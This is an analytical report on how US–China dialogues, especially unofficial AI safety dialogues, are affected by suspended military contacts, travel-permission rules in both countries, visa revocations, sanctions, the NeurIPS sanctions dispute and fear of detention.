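In February 2023, with the military contacts still frozen, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing because a Chinese balloon was crossing the United States. An American fighter shot the balloon down the next day. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart that same day, but Beijing refused.

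In 2009, when Haenle was on the National Security Council staff, he saw direct talks with the Chinese military help resolve an incident in which Chinese vessels had harassed the American surveillance ship *Impeccable*. Successes of this kind rarely make the news, so the public record probably understates how often the channels work. Haenle acknowledges that top leaders, not working-level channels, settled the EP-3 crisis, and that the officials at either end of a crisis line often lack authority to negotiate. The lost contact may therefore matter less than the arithmetic suggests. But officials would need much less authority to explain that a malfunctioning AI system was not an attack than to negotiate a settlement over a captured crew.

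### Whether unofficial channels follow

The 2022 countermeasures stopped only official contacts. If unofficial dialogues tend to stop when official ones do anyway, the meeting record should have a gap after August 2022.

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI, a Track 2 channel, comes closest to having a full record. Its sixth round took place by video on 7 April 2022, four months before the countermeasures, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts Round VI of US-China AI Dialogue on Security* (2022). No date was found for the seventh. The eighth took place in Milan on 29 September 2023, about seven weeks before the summit that reopened military contact, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the 8th Round of "US-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023) reports that a working group on terminology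 met by video the same month and compared 25 terms that appeared on both sides' lists.

The dialogue survived the freeze, then, but the numbering of its rounds suggests that it slowed down.

| Period | Official contact | Rounds at start and end | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 – April 2022 | Military exchanges already reduced | 1st and 6th | 6 months |
| April 2022 – September 2023 | Military talks frozen from August 2022 | 6th and 8th | 9 months |
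| September 2023 – October 2024 | Military talks return; official AI talks in May 2024 | 8th and 11th | 4 months |
| October 2024 – February 2026 | No official AI talks | 11th and 14th | 5 months |

The slowest period coincides with the military freeze, but it also includes the last nine months of China's pandemic travel controls, and two gaps are too few to separate the causes. Attendance does not appear to have fallen. Tsinghua counted more than 30 members at the 2022 and 2023 rounds and again at the thirteenth, which met in Dubai, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025). Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that more than 40 attended the fourteenth in Munich in February 2026.

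The long gap in official AI talks after May 2024 did not visibly change the pace of the meetings. The tenth round was held in Bali a month after the Geneva talks, and four more followed before the governments met again. Private money probably helped. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) credits two foundations with paying for meetings in neutral countries, so the organisers did not need money from either government or a host in either capital.

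Other unofficial dialogues continued during the 2025 trade conflict. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs held the third meeting of its own AI dialogue with Americans by video that February, according to the institute's *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue* (2025). Tsinghua and the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, held an online session on AI on 3 April, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS and Carnegie Endowment for International Peace Co-host* (2025). Trump had announced sweeping tariffs on Chinese and other imports the day before.

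In October 2025 Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods after Beijing tightened its controls on rare-earth exports. Ten days later, American and Chinese security experts met in the Chinese province of Guizhou for an annual dialogue then in its fifteenth year, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025). The committee's digital economy dialogue took place in Beijing at the end of the month. Its sixth round was in December 2023, according to that round's memorandum, and its seventh was in October 2024, so the trade conflict did not interrupt its yearly schedule.

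Conveners have much more reason to announce meetings they held than meetings they cancelled, so these records make unofficial channels look sturdier than they are. The records also don't show whether Track 2 could survive if a government barred its own citizens from taking part, which the 2022 list did not test.

Contact may also be declining outside the organised dialogues. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Chinese and American researchers had increasingly limited chances to engage directly, even as the number of Track 2 dialogues grew. Counting dialogues would therefore not capture the loss of informal contact.

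### The case for suspension, and the reply

A government that carries on as normal after a grave offence can seem to accept it. Suspending dialogues shows disapproval without killing anyone, and the other options are often worse. The gesture is more convincing than a written protest because the suspending side gives up something too. Kan reports that sceptics in Washington doubted whether military contacts served American aims and feared that they improved the Chinese military's fighting ability. Such sceptics would see almost no loss in suspending them.

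Some Chinese scholars object to the contacts for other reasons. In 2021, they told Haenle that talks about military operations were an unwelcome endorsement of American forces in the western Pacific. Others considered contact counterproductive because it reduces the uncertainty that they thought helped deter the United States. A Chinese defence ministry spokesperson said Washington should not ask for a hotline while building up its forces in the region.

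But a government can express anger without closing the channels that prevent accidents. Rumsfeld ruled out ship visits and social contacts, and NASA kept the space station out of its dispute with Russia. Repeating a suspension also weakens the signal. After China suspended exchanges over Taiwan arms sales for the second time in little over a year, Gates publicly defended the sales as settled American policy. Kan notes that Presidents Bush and Obama let pending sales build up and notified Congress of them all on one day. The suspensions may therefore have affected the timing of sales, but that would be a small return for the lost contact.

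This reply is convincing for a government that only wants to register a protest, because cancelling a visit or a ceremony sends much the same message as cancelling a maritime safety meeting, with less risk to the crews at sea. It won't persuade an official who wants the rival to feel unsafe, since closing the safety channel serves that purpose.

### An AI dialogue built on summits and trade talks

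Both the Geneva talks of May 2024 and the current official AI dialogue began with an agreement between leaders. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reported that the Geneva talks came out of the meeting between Biden and Xi near San Francisco. The same summit reopened military contact. A summit is a good place to start a channel because leaders can overrule reluctant ministries. But starting there also makes the channel a symbol of good relations, so it is an obvious thing to suspend when relations sour.

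Climate talks are the closest precedent. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing treated the 2024 AI talks somewhat like earlier climate dialogues, partly as a technical discussion and partly as a "cooperation pillar" of the wider relationship. The Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led the AI talks, with technical agencies in support. Beijing still suspended the climate talks in 2022, although their status as a pillar may help explain why they resumed first.

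Moving the AI dialogue into the trade consultations changes which disputes could interrupt it. The countermeasures of 2022 did not suspend any economic talks, and the US Treasury Secretary and the Chinese vice premier for economic affairs met in Zurich in January 2023, while military contact was still frozen. Their successors now lead the AI dialogue. A dialogue housed with the trade negotiators might survive a dispute over Taiwan that closed the military channels, but it would be more exposed to a dispute over tariffs or computer chips.

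American officials have tried to limit that exposure. They kept chip export controls out of the September talks at which they proposed the incident alert, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. But on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

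The meeting went ahead, and according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Contact between the leaders therefore survived a new restriction on AI itself. This is encouraging, but both leaders also had a tariff deal to finish and may have been unwilling to risk it. According to the same report, Trump and Xi will probably decide the fate of the tariff truce when they meet again in Miami in mid-December. If those negotiations collapse, Beijing and Washington will each be looking for a way to penalize the other, and suspending the AI dialogue will be one option.

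The incident channel may be no safer from suspension. China cancelled the maritime safety meetings during its largest exercises around Taiwan in decades, even though the meetings existed to prevent accidents between the two militaries. Neither government appears to have publicly promised to keep the AI channel open if other contacts are suspended.

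## Permission from the participants' own government to take part and to travel

The Chinese countermeasures of August 2022 stopped officials from meeting but did not restrict private experts. A government can restrict its private citizens too. Every US–China channel needs participants from both countries, so if either government made all its experts ask permission before meeting foreigners or going abroad, every channel, including the unofficial ones, would depend on that permission.

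Dialogues are more likely to collapse together when a single office decides whether delegates can attend than when their employers decide separately. In an invented example, a dialogue expects twelve delegates from one country and collapses if five or more can't come. If twelve employers decide separately and each refuses 20% of the time, the dialogue collapses about 7% of the time, and two such dialogues with different delegates both collapse about 0.5% of the time. If a single office decides for everyone and refuses everyone 20% of the time, both dialogues collapse 20% of the time. Each delegate faces the same 20% risk in either case, so they could not tell from their own experience which system was in place.

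### Two layers of permission in China

A Chinese expert may be unable to travel because an employer withholds approval or because the state imposes an exit ban. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, explain that these have different legal bases. An employee who travels without the employer's approval, or fails to hand back a passport, has generally committed an internal disciplinary offence. Border officers enforce an exit ban only if a competent authority has formally imposed one and notified them. An employer's approval does not prevent another authority from imposing a ban, so participants who have their employers' consent may still be stopped at the airport.

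In China, whether someone needs permission to go abroad depends on their job. Staff of ministries, state universities and state research institutes who travel on official business normally apply through their employer's foreign affairs office, which looks at the invitation, the itinerary and who is paying. The office either approves the trip or sends the application to a higher body, depending on the institution's rank. The travellers use a special passport for official business, which the employer or a foreign affairs office keeps between trips. Guidance issued in 2016 exempted academic exchanges from the limits on number of trips, days abroad and group size that apply to officials, but academics still have to apply for permission.

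The law on state secrets is stricter. People with access to secrets need approval to leave the country, and the authorities must refuse if they think the departure would harm national security. These restrictions continue for a period after the person leaves the post, so recent retirees may still need approval even if organisers invite them to avoid needing an employer's permission.

Universities commonly ask staff to apply for permission weeks or months ahead, but nobody has published figures on how long decisions about AI meetings take. Moving a meeting online does not always avoid the wait, because some universities also require staff to get approval for video meetings with foreign organisations.

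Tsinghua, which co-hosts the dialogue with Brookings, is a state university, and so are many of the other institutions that send Chinese delegates abroad. Normally each one decides separately, so one cautious university need not affect the rest. But they all follow central guidance, and if Beijing told them to stop approving meetings with Americans, they would all refuse permission.

### The curbs on AI staff at private companies

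Private companies used to offer a partial way around this system. In early March 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to Timsina (2025), officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the United States would detain executives and use them as bargaining chips. The warnings came from officials in technology hubs including Beijing and Shanghai, and did not amount to a formal ban (GZERO Media, 2025).

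Later that month, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, *The Information* reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns the AI company DeepSeek, was holding the passports of key research staff so that they could not leave the country without approval. The technology site The Decoder said it was unconfirmed whether management or the government had ordered this. A government order could also apply to competitors' staff, while a company protecting its trade secrets would restrict only its own.

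DeepSeek's founder declined an invitation to the AI summit in Paris that February, according to Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel*. This is poor evidence of a government restriction, because it happened before the reported advice and a busy founder can have many reasons to skip a summit.

In 2026 Chinese authorities reportedly used an exit ban while investigating the sale of Manus, an AI firm that started in China and moved to Singapore. The American company Meta had agreed to buy it for $2 billion. The *Financial Times* reported that the authorities had barred two co-founders from leaving China during the investigation. *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), by the Japanese export-control centre CISTEC, dates the reported ban on Manus's chief executive to March. In April Beijing demanded that Meta unwind the purchase, according to *China restricts travel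 for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026).

On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported a broader restriction, under which Chinese government agencies had begun requiring some people in advanced AI work at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before any trip abroad. ThePrint published the full report as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026). Some private-sector engineers had previously had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need consent. The people who now needed approval included founders, researchers and executives, and officials chose them for their individual importance to the country, not just for their rank or employer. Bloomberg's sources did not say how many people needed approval, which office granted it or how long it took. They said the policy was not necessarily connected to Manus.

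On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the authorities had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. According to Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令* (2026), a Taiwanese summary, the rule was not a blanket travel ban, and it was unclear whether it covered every listed person's family. Officials reportedly planned to add more people over time.

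| Date | Measure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Advice to AI leaders to avoid the United States | Unnamed sources in the *Wall Street Journal* |
| March 2025 | High-Flyer holds passports of key DeepSeek staff | Report in *The Information* |
| March 2026 | Exit ban on Manus executives | Report in the *Financial Times* |
| May 2026 | Some AI staff at private firms need approval to travel | Unnamed sources in Bloomberg |
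| 1 July 2026 | Limits on sending technical staff abroad in connection with prohibited exports | Published regulation |
| 15 September 2026 | Exit bans for violating technology controls | Published regulation |
| 28 September 2026 | Approval requirement extended to some families | Unnamed sources in Bloomberg |

The only evidence for the approval requirement is two reports by one news agency, both based on anonymous sources. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions in May. The reports are plausible, since Beijing has long restricted nuclear scientists and executives of state firms in similar ways and was tightening its published technology rules in the same months. But the reports don't show that the requirement has stopped anyone from attending an AI safety dialogue.

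### What the published rules allow

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued rules on outbound investment on 1 June 2026. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe them as the first systematic regulation of Chinese investors' activities abroad. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* quotes a clause that restricts "dispatching technical personnel across borders" and providing technical guidance or training abroad, in relation to prohibited exports. Flying to Geneva to discuss how to report AI incidents does not obviously fall under this clause. But explaining in detail how a company tests its model might count as technical guidance, and a cautious employer could refuse the trip rather than find out whether the technology is a prohibited export.

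The exit regulation, State Council Order No. 841, took effect on 15 September. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets the commerce ministry and other central departments bar citizens from leaving if they violate export-control, technology-trade or other regulations in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. It sets no maximum length for a ban. Under Article 6, the authority must give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, unless telling them could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Some travellers may therefore learn of a ban only at the border.

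Lawyers and officials disagree about how broadly the regulation applies. China's immigration agency said it would not affect ordinary study, business or tourism, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026). An unnamed professor at China People's Police University told the newspaper that Article 4 requires both a violation and a possible danger to security, so it does not target academic exchange. Song and Guan likewise conclude that the authorities cannot lawfully bar people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. CISTEC reads the article more broadly, as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if no specific export-control law has been broken.

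The wording favours the narrower interpretation, because the technology clause begins with a violation. But in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore warned that the authorities can define security offences vaguely and change them easily. He added that outsiders would learn only from actual cases how Beijing applies the rules.

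On the narrower interpretation, Order No. 841 does not explain what Bloomberg reported. Article 4 sets penalties for conduct, but people were reportedly listed because of their importance, and the article does not require an executive's spouse to ask permission for a holiday. The approvals presumably rest on secrecy rules, pressure on employers or unpublished instructions. A convener who reads only the published law would therefore underestimate how much participation depends on government permission.

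Article 3 also affects conveners directly. Travellers must give true reasons for a trip and provide documents or electronic data if officials ask. Anyone who issues an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy and must help officials check it. Conveners who describe a discreet Track 2 meeting as a general academic workshop could therefore get their guests into trouble.

### American limits by job, clearance and funding

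Americans do not need permission to leave their country, and a professor at a private university can usually fly to a dialogue in Beijing without asking the government. But the State Department may refuse a passport if the secretary of state determines that the applicant's activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security or foreign policy. Global Times pointed this out in defending the Chinese rules. The Supreme Court upheld the revocation of a passport on such grounds in 1981, in the case of Philip Agee, a former intelligence officer who was exposing American agents.

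The US government can also restrict travel to a particular country. In September 2017 it made US passports invalid for travel to North Korea without special permission, so any unofficial dialogue in Pyongyang needed the State Department's consent for every participant travelling on a US passport. It has placed no such restriction on travel to China. Apart from such travel restrictions, it controls contact mainly through people who are employed or paid by it or hold its security clearances.

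In July 2025 the Pentagon withdrew its speakers from the Aspen Security Forum, an annual conference in Colorado, shortly before it began. Politico then reported that the department had suspended participation in think-tank and research events until further notice. A Pentagon spokesperson said the public affairs office would vet every outside event to which defence officials were invited, so that the department did not lend its name to organisations opposed to the administration's values. Although the policy was not aimed at China, a Track 1.5 dialogue on military AI needs serving officials, and the vetting office could keep them out of every such dialogue, whoever convened it. The department does make exceptions, such as when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke at the Reagan National Defense Forum that December.

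Former officials may need permission too. Under a directive that the Director of National Intelligence put into force in 2017, people with access to classified information must normally obtain approval for private foreign travel and report certain contacts with foreigners. Some former officials keep a clearance for consulting work, and Track 2 conveners often want them most because they understand weapons programmes and still know the officials who run them. Each agency handles its own people, so approvals are less closely linked than they would be under a single office, but a stricter directive would bind all of them.

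The Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories employ specialists in nuclear weapons and supercomputing, and the department can stop all of them from attending a foreign meeting on official business. Private contractors run nearly all the laboratories, but the department's rules on official foreign travel cover contractors' staff as well as civil servants. Since 2019 the department has also barred laboratory staff from joining talent-recruitment programmes run by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, though this ban does not forbid conversation with Chinese scientists.

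The Wolf Amendment forbids NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China unless Congress specifically authorises it or the agency certifies that the cooperation meets certain conditions. The White House office is relevant here because it advises the president on AI. Congress first passed the amendment in 2011 at the urging of Representative Frank Wolf and has renewed it in later spending laws.

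In May 2011 that office joined two dialogues with Chinese officials anyway. The Justice Department argued that Congress could not constitutionally block the president's diplomacy in this way. Congress's auditors disagreed and found that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the meetings. Congress cut the office's budget by about a third for the following year. Congress can therefore discourage official contact even when the president wants it.

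The certification route has kept some safety contact open. NASA must consult the FBI and certify that an exchange carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology and involves no Chinese officials known to have a direct role in human rights abuses. In early 2021 it exchanged orbital data with China's space agency to reduce the risk of a collision between their spacecraft at Mars. But the certification must reach Congress 30 days before an exchange, which makes this route far too slow for a warning about an AI system that has already malfunctioned.

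Both governments can thus keep a large share of their best-informed specialists at home. If the American side of a dialogue lost every official, laboratory scientist and clearance holder, it could still recruit from private universities, think tanks and AI companies. The Chinese side could recruit far fewer people outside state institutions, and the reported curbs would make that pool smaller.

### Russia's ban on the convener

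Russia's law on "undesirable" organisations, passed in May 2015, targets the organisation that arranges the contact. The Prosecutor General, with the Foreign Ministry's agreement, can declare a foreign organisation a threat to state security without going to court. The organisation must then stop working in Russia, and Russians who take part in its activities risk a fine for a first offence and prison for a repeat. Amendments in 2021 extended the offence to participation abroad. A Russian scientist may therefore be free to fly to Vienna and talk to Americans there, but face prosecution for joining a dialogue if an "undesirable" organisation arranged it.

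Prosecutors designated the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, in 2019. In 2021 they designated Bard, an American college that had run a joint programme with St Petersburg State University for more than two decades. The university then ended the partnership.

Designating one organisation can end all of its contacts with Russians at once, but dialogues run by other conveners remain legal. Spreading dialogues across several conveners therefore gives some protection against this law, though none against a government that refuses to let its experts travel. The protection lasts only until prosecutors designate the other conveners too, and it may weaken sooner if participants avoid a think tank that they expect to be designated next.

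### Delays, substitutes and silence

If a government refuses permission outright, the delegate will be absent, but the organisers may never learn why, since the delegate can blame illness or a busy term. Delay is harder to recognise, because an office can prevent a visit without refusing it, simply by answering after the meeting has begun. Approval is also likely to take longer during a crisis, when officials are reluctant to authorise a trip that their superiors may later question.

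The replacement of one kind of expert with another can go unnoticed. If an Alibaba engineer cannot travel, the Chinese organiser can send a professor of international relations, and the dialogue goes ahead with the usual number of people. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has kept up its attendance since 2022, but readers can't tell from headcounts whether the same kinds of expert still come. A professor may be better than an engineer at explaining Chinese policy, but worse at explaining how a company would detect that its model had entered someone else's servers.

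If one approval rule removed the company engineers from several dialogues, those dialogues would all lose the same function, which is a common-mode failure. They would still meet, so a calendar of rounds would not show the loss. This is probably the most likely effect of the curbs reported in 2026, because the curbs apply to selected individuals and leave policy scholars under the older rules.

Delegates who do travel may say less. Article 4 of the Chinese regulation also covers unlawful or criminal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests. After an embassy or another body has verified the conduct, the provincial government where the person lives can ban further travel for six months to three years from the person's return. Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) drew attention to this clause because it applies to conduct outside the country. A delegate who criticises a Chinese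 company's safety testing at a closed meeting has probably broken no law, but can't be sure how an official at home would classify the remark and can avoid the risk by keeping quiet.

American officials can be overcautious too. In 2013 NASA staff cited the legal restrictions when they turned away Chinese astronomers who wanted to attend an exoplanet conference in California. Wolf wrote to the agency that his amendment covered bilateral dealings with the Chinese government, not individual scientists at an open conference, and NASA reversed the decision. Staff had presumably thought that refusing the astronomers was safer than risking a breach.

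Nobody has measured how much delegates censor themselves in AI dialogues. Organisers could watch for delegates who stop raising subjects they used to discuss, but a delegate who had lost interest would look the same.

### The case for approved delegates

Approval has advantages too. Delegates whose government approved the trip and expects a report have someone to tell what they learned. They may also speak more freely than people who came without permission, because they know roughly which subjects their superiors will tolerate. A government that lets well-connected experts attend has also shown at least some interest in the conversation.

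Soviet scientists needed their government's permission to attend the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957. In the 1960s, American participants argued that defences against missiles would drive both countries to build more missiles. Many of the Soviet scientists rejected this argument at first. The two governments limited such defences by treaty in 1972. Historians can't separate the scientists' influence from everything else that led to the treaty, but the Soviet participants were worth persuading because they had access to their country's leaders.

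This is a good reason to want approved delegates in some channels, but a weaker reason to accept them in all. If every delegate reports to the same government, that government may learn little from a second dialogue that it did not learn from the first, and both will stop if it withdraws its permission. Approved delegates are also less likely to reveal that experts at home disagree with official policy, which the other side would often like to know.

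A better mix of participants would include some people who can report to their government and others who can attend without its consent. On the American side, professors and company researchers without clearances can attend without consent. In China, employees of private AI companies were among the few who could. The curbs reported since May 2026 apply to those employees, though only Chinese officials know how many people are on the list.

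## Visas, entry bans and the choice of meeting place

A Chinese professor who has permission to leave China for a dialogue still needs the host country's permission to enter. All dialogues held in the United States rely on the same visa system to admit their Chinese delegates, and the same is true of American delegates to dialogues held in China.

A visitor to the United States needs a visa from a consular officer and then permission to enter from a border officer at the airport. The State Department can also revoke a visa at any time. A 1952 law lets the president suspend the entry of any class of foreigners whose arrival would harm American interests, so a single order could keep the Chinese delegates out of every dialogue held in the United States. Chinese law lets officials refuse a visa or turn a visitor back at the border without giving a reason.

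An official can also keep someone out by not deciding in time. In April 2019 Michael Pillsbury, an American defence scholar who had advised President Trump, missed a conference in Beijing because China's Foreign Ministry never answered his visa application, according to NPR's *Visas Are The Newest Weapon In U.S.-China Rivalry*.

### Chinese scholars who lost their US visas

In January 2018, two FBI agents stopped Zhu Feng, a professor of international relations at Nanjing University, as he was boarding a flight home from Los Angeles. They crossed out his ten-year US visa. Agents had already questioned him when he arrived for a conference in San Diego. They wanted to know which of his colleagues were close to Chinese intelligence, and he declined to cooperate, according to *FBI Bars Some China Scholars From Visiting the U.S. Over Spying Fears* (Perlez, 2019). Chinese and American academics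 told Perlez that in about a year Washington had cancelled or put under review the visas of as many as 30 Chinese social scientists, institute directors and policy experts.

Two of the Chinese scholars who lost their US visas, Wu Baiyi of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Wang Wen of the Chongyang Institute, a Beijing think tank, had attended the same event at the Carter Center in Atlanta. FBI agents interviewed Wu while he was there. The timing doesn't prove that either man lost his visa because he attended, but a meeting of well-connected Chinese scholars makes them easy for agents to find.

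US officials told Wang that he could apply for a single-entry visa if he listed 15 years of travel, and he refused. A ten-year visa covers dozens of meetings with one decision, while single-entry visas need a new decision before each meeting, which a dispute that week can affect. Pillsbury thought the change was fair because China had long made Americans apply each time.

The State Department said Chinese intelligence services were increasingly using visiting scholars to target Americans. The US embassy denied a widespread campaign and said more than 350,000 Chinese students and scholars had come in 2018. Jin Canrong, a Renmin University scholar whom the FBI had also interviewed, told Global Times that visa cancellations were not common. Thirty people are fewer than one in ten thousand of the 2018 visitors, but about that many attend a round of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, so a policy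 with little effect on the national figures could still keep out enough people to empty a dialogue.

The scholars most likely to lose a visa are also among the most useful delegates. Jerome Cohen, an American specialist in Chinese law who had met Zhu at Track 2 dialogues, told NPR that Zhu was valuable because the Foreign Ministry, the military and the intelligence services all valued him. The FBI had asked Zhu about his links with the Foreign Ministry and the military. Counterintelligence officers may have good reason to distrust such links, and Zhu said he could not turn away a Chinese security official who came to his office. But if governments exclude people for their official contacts, every dialogue loses the delegates who could take a message back to their own government.

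### Bans on whole categories of visitor

In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military bodies. The White House's *Proclamation 10043 of May 29, 2020* (2020) justified the ban as a defence against the theft of sensitive technology. By 8 September the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation, according to a spokeswoman quoted in The Express Tribune. Consular officers refused another 1,964 in fiscal year 2021, according to Law and Border, an immigration law firm's site.

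President Biden kept the entry ban. An August 2024 update to Boston University's guidance, *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US for Small Number of Graduate* (2021), described border officers questioning students about activities the proclamation covers. Some were refused entry and lost every valid visa in their passports.

The proclamation covers student and exchange visas. A professor who flies in for a two-day dialogue normally travels on a business visa, so the ban affects the dialogues mainly indirectly, by keeping out young researchers who might have made American friends and become delegates ten years later.

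American policy changed direction several times in 2025. In May, Fortune (2025) reported, Secretary of State Marco Rubio halted new visa interviews for international students while the State Department prepared closer checks of their social media. A day later he announced a campaign to revoke Chinese students' visas. Earlier that year the administration had tried and failed to end the legal status of at least 1,800 foreign students, many of them Chinese, according to GPB, a public broadcaster in Georgia. By September Trump said he hoped to admit more Chinese students. The interview halt applied to all nationalities, so it could have stopped Chinese exchange scholars who needed a new visa, even though its cause was unrelated to China.

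In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security limited students and exchange visitors to four-year stays, after which they must apply for an extension, according to Reuters' *US to tighten visa rules for foreign students, exchange visitors and journalists* (2026). The rule allows foreign journalists to stay 240 days, but Chinese journalists only 90. Beijing hinted at retaliation, Chen reported in *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules* (2026).

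Larger figures from the same summer are weaker evidence of policy towards China. Xinhua's *U.S. revokes over 175,000 visas since Trump's second term began* (2026) reported that the State Department had revoked more than 175,000 visas since January 2025, mostly after encounters with the police. This total covers visitors from all countries. Later in August, Caixin's *Business Brief (Aug. 26)* (2026) reported that the administration was planning to revoke more than 200,000 in a single campaign.

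Even a valid visa does not guarantee entry. Chinese consular officials said that in spring 2026 border officers at Seattle's airport inspected about 20 Chinese scholars on their way to an academic conference and refused them entry, although all had visas. Associated Press' *China urges travelers to avoid Seattle airport after 20 scholars were denied* (2026) reported this account and included no American explanation. The two governments were preparing a summit at the time (China-US Focus, 2026), so warmer relations between leaders had not made the border predictable. In 2021, according to a Chinese government complaint reported in The World (2021), officers in Houston turned back three students with visas after finding photographs of military training on their phones.

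Organised dialogues nonetheless continued in both countries in 2026. A senior Chinese delegation, including the former ambassador Cui Tiankai, spent five days in the United States in February and co-hosted a Track 2 meeting in New York, according to Tsinghua CISS. The Asia Society went to Beijing in August for a Track 1.5 dialogue, according to the Caixin brief that also reported the planned revocations. Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology, took part in several Track 2 discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing that summer, according to NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). Both governments could stop such meetings by refusing entry to visitors, but neither was doing so systematically.

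### China's entry bans and sanctions

Perlez reported that China had refused visas to influential American critics of its human rights record for decades before the FBI's campaign. *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026), by a working group of the US-China Education Trust, found that Beijing still denies visas to some American scholars because of the subjects they study. No public count exists, so nobody can compare the two countries' refusals.

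China has also sanctioned scholars by name. In March 2021, after the European Union sanctioned Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang, China sanctioned several European scholars and the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank. It barred the scholars and their families from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. Days later it added a British academic, Joanne Smith Finley, in a similar dispute with Britain.

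In April 2023 China sanctioned two American institutions, the Hudson Institute and the Reagan Library, for hosting Taiwan's president. It barred their leaders from the country and told Chinese universities and other organisations not to cooperate with them. The entry ban affects only meetings in China, but the ban on cooperation would also stop a Chinese university from joining Hudson at a dialogue in Geneva. Russia's law on "undesirable" organisations likewise applies to meetings abroad.

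### The NeurIPS sanctions rule

American sanctions briefly shut Chinese institutions out of NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2026, although its main venue was in Australia. Tens of thousands of researchers present new work at the annual meeting, and Tsinghua University contributed more papers than any other institution in 2025. On 23 March, the organisers published a handbook that barred papers from sanctioned institutions and linked to a US Treasury search tool. The tool covers several kinds of restriction, including a list that limits American investment in companies such as Huawei and SenseTime but does not forbid reviewing their papers.

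Four days later the organisers corrected the link and apologised. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between its foundation and its lawyers and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported that NeurIPS had intended to apply only a narrower list aimed at groups such as drug traffickers and terrorists.

Chinese scientific bodies had already begun to respond. In its *Statement* (2026), dated the day of the apology, the China Association for Science and Technology stopped funding scholars to attend that year's conference. It also stopped accepting NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements in applications for its projects, though it would still recognise their influence if Chinese scientific societies had evaluated them fairly. The China Computer Federation and the Chinese Association of Automation urged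 members not to submit papers, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026).

The association did not change its position after the apology. One Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier conferences told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared that taking part would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. A clerical error had caused the dispute. The organisers corrected it within a week, but they couldn't reverse the Chinese boycott, which was a separate decision. NeurIPS opens on 6 December 2026, so it is too early to know how much the boycott will reduce Chinese attendance.

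### Fear of detention

Fear can also keep travellers at home when no ban applies. Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat, worked for the International Crisis Group, which tries to prevent wars, and regularly met Chinese officials and scholars. Chinese security officers detained him in Beijing on 10 December 2018. Nine days earlier, Canadian police had arrested Meng Wanzhou, chief financial officer of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States. China accused Kovrig of spying and denied that the cases were connected, but held him for more than a thousand days and freed him just after Meng's release.

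In January 2019 more than a hundred scholars and former diplomats wrote to Xi Jinping that they would have to be more cautious about travelling to China, even though they still had their visas. The risk to any one of them was small, but they had all read the same news and many did the same kind of work as Kovrig. One arrest can therefore discourage delegates to several dialogues at once.

An exit ban on one visitor can have the same effect, because a bank or university that fears for one employee will often keep the others at home too. In July 2025 the American bank Wells Fargo suspended all staff travel to China after Chinese authorities stopped one of its bankers from leaving. China's Foreign Ministry said the banker was involved in a criminal case.

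Employers also base their travel rules on government travel advice. In November 2024 the US State Department lowered its warning for mainland China from level three of four to level two. Many American universities require special approval for trips to countries at level three or above, so a return to level three would probably delay or stop delegates from many universities at once, regardless of whether those universities supported the dialogues.

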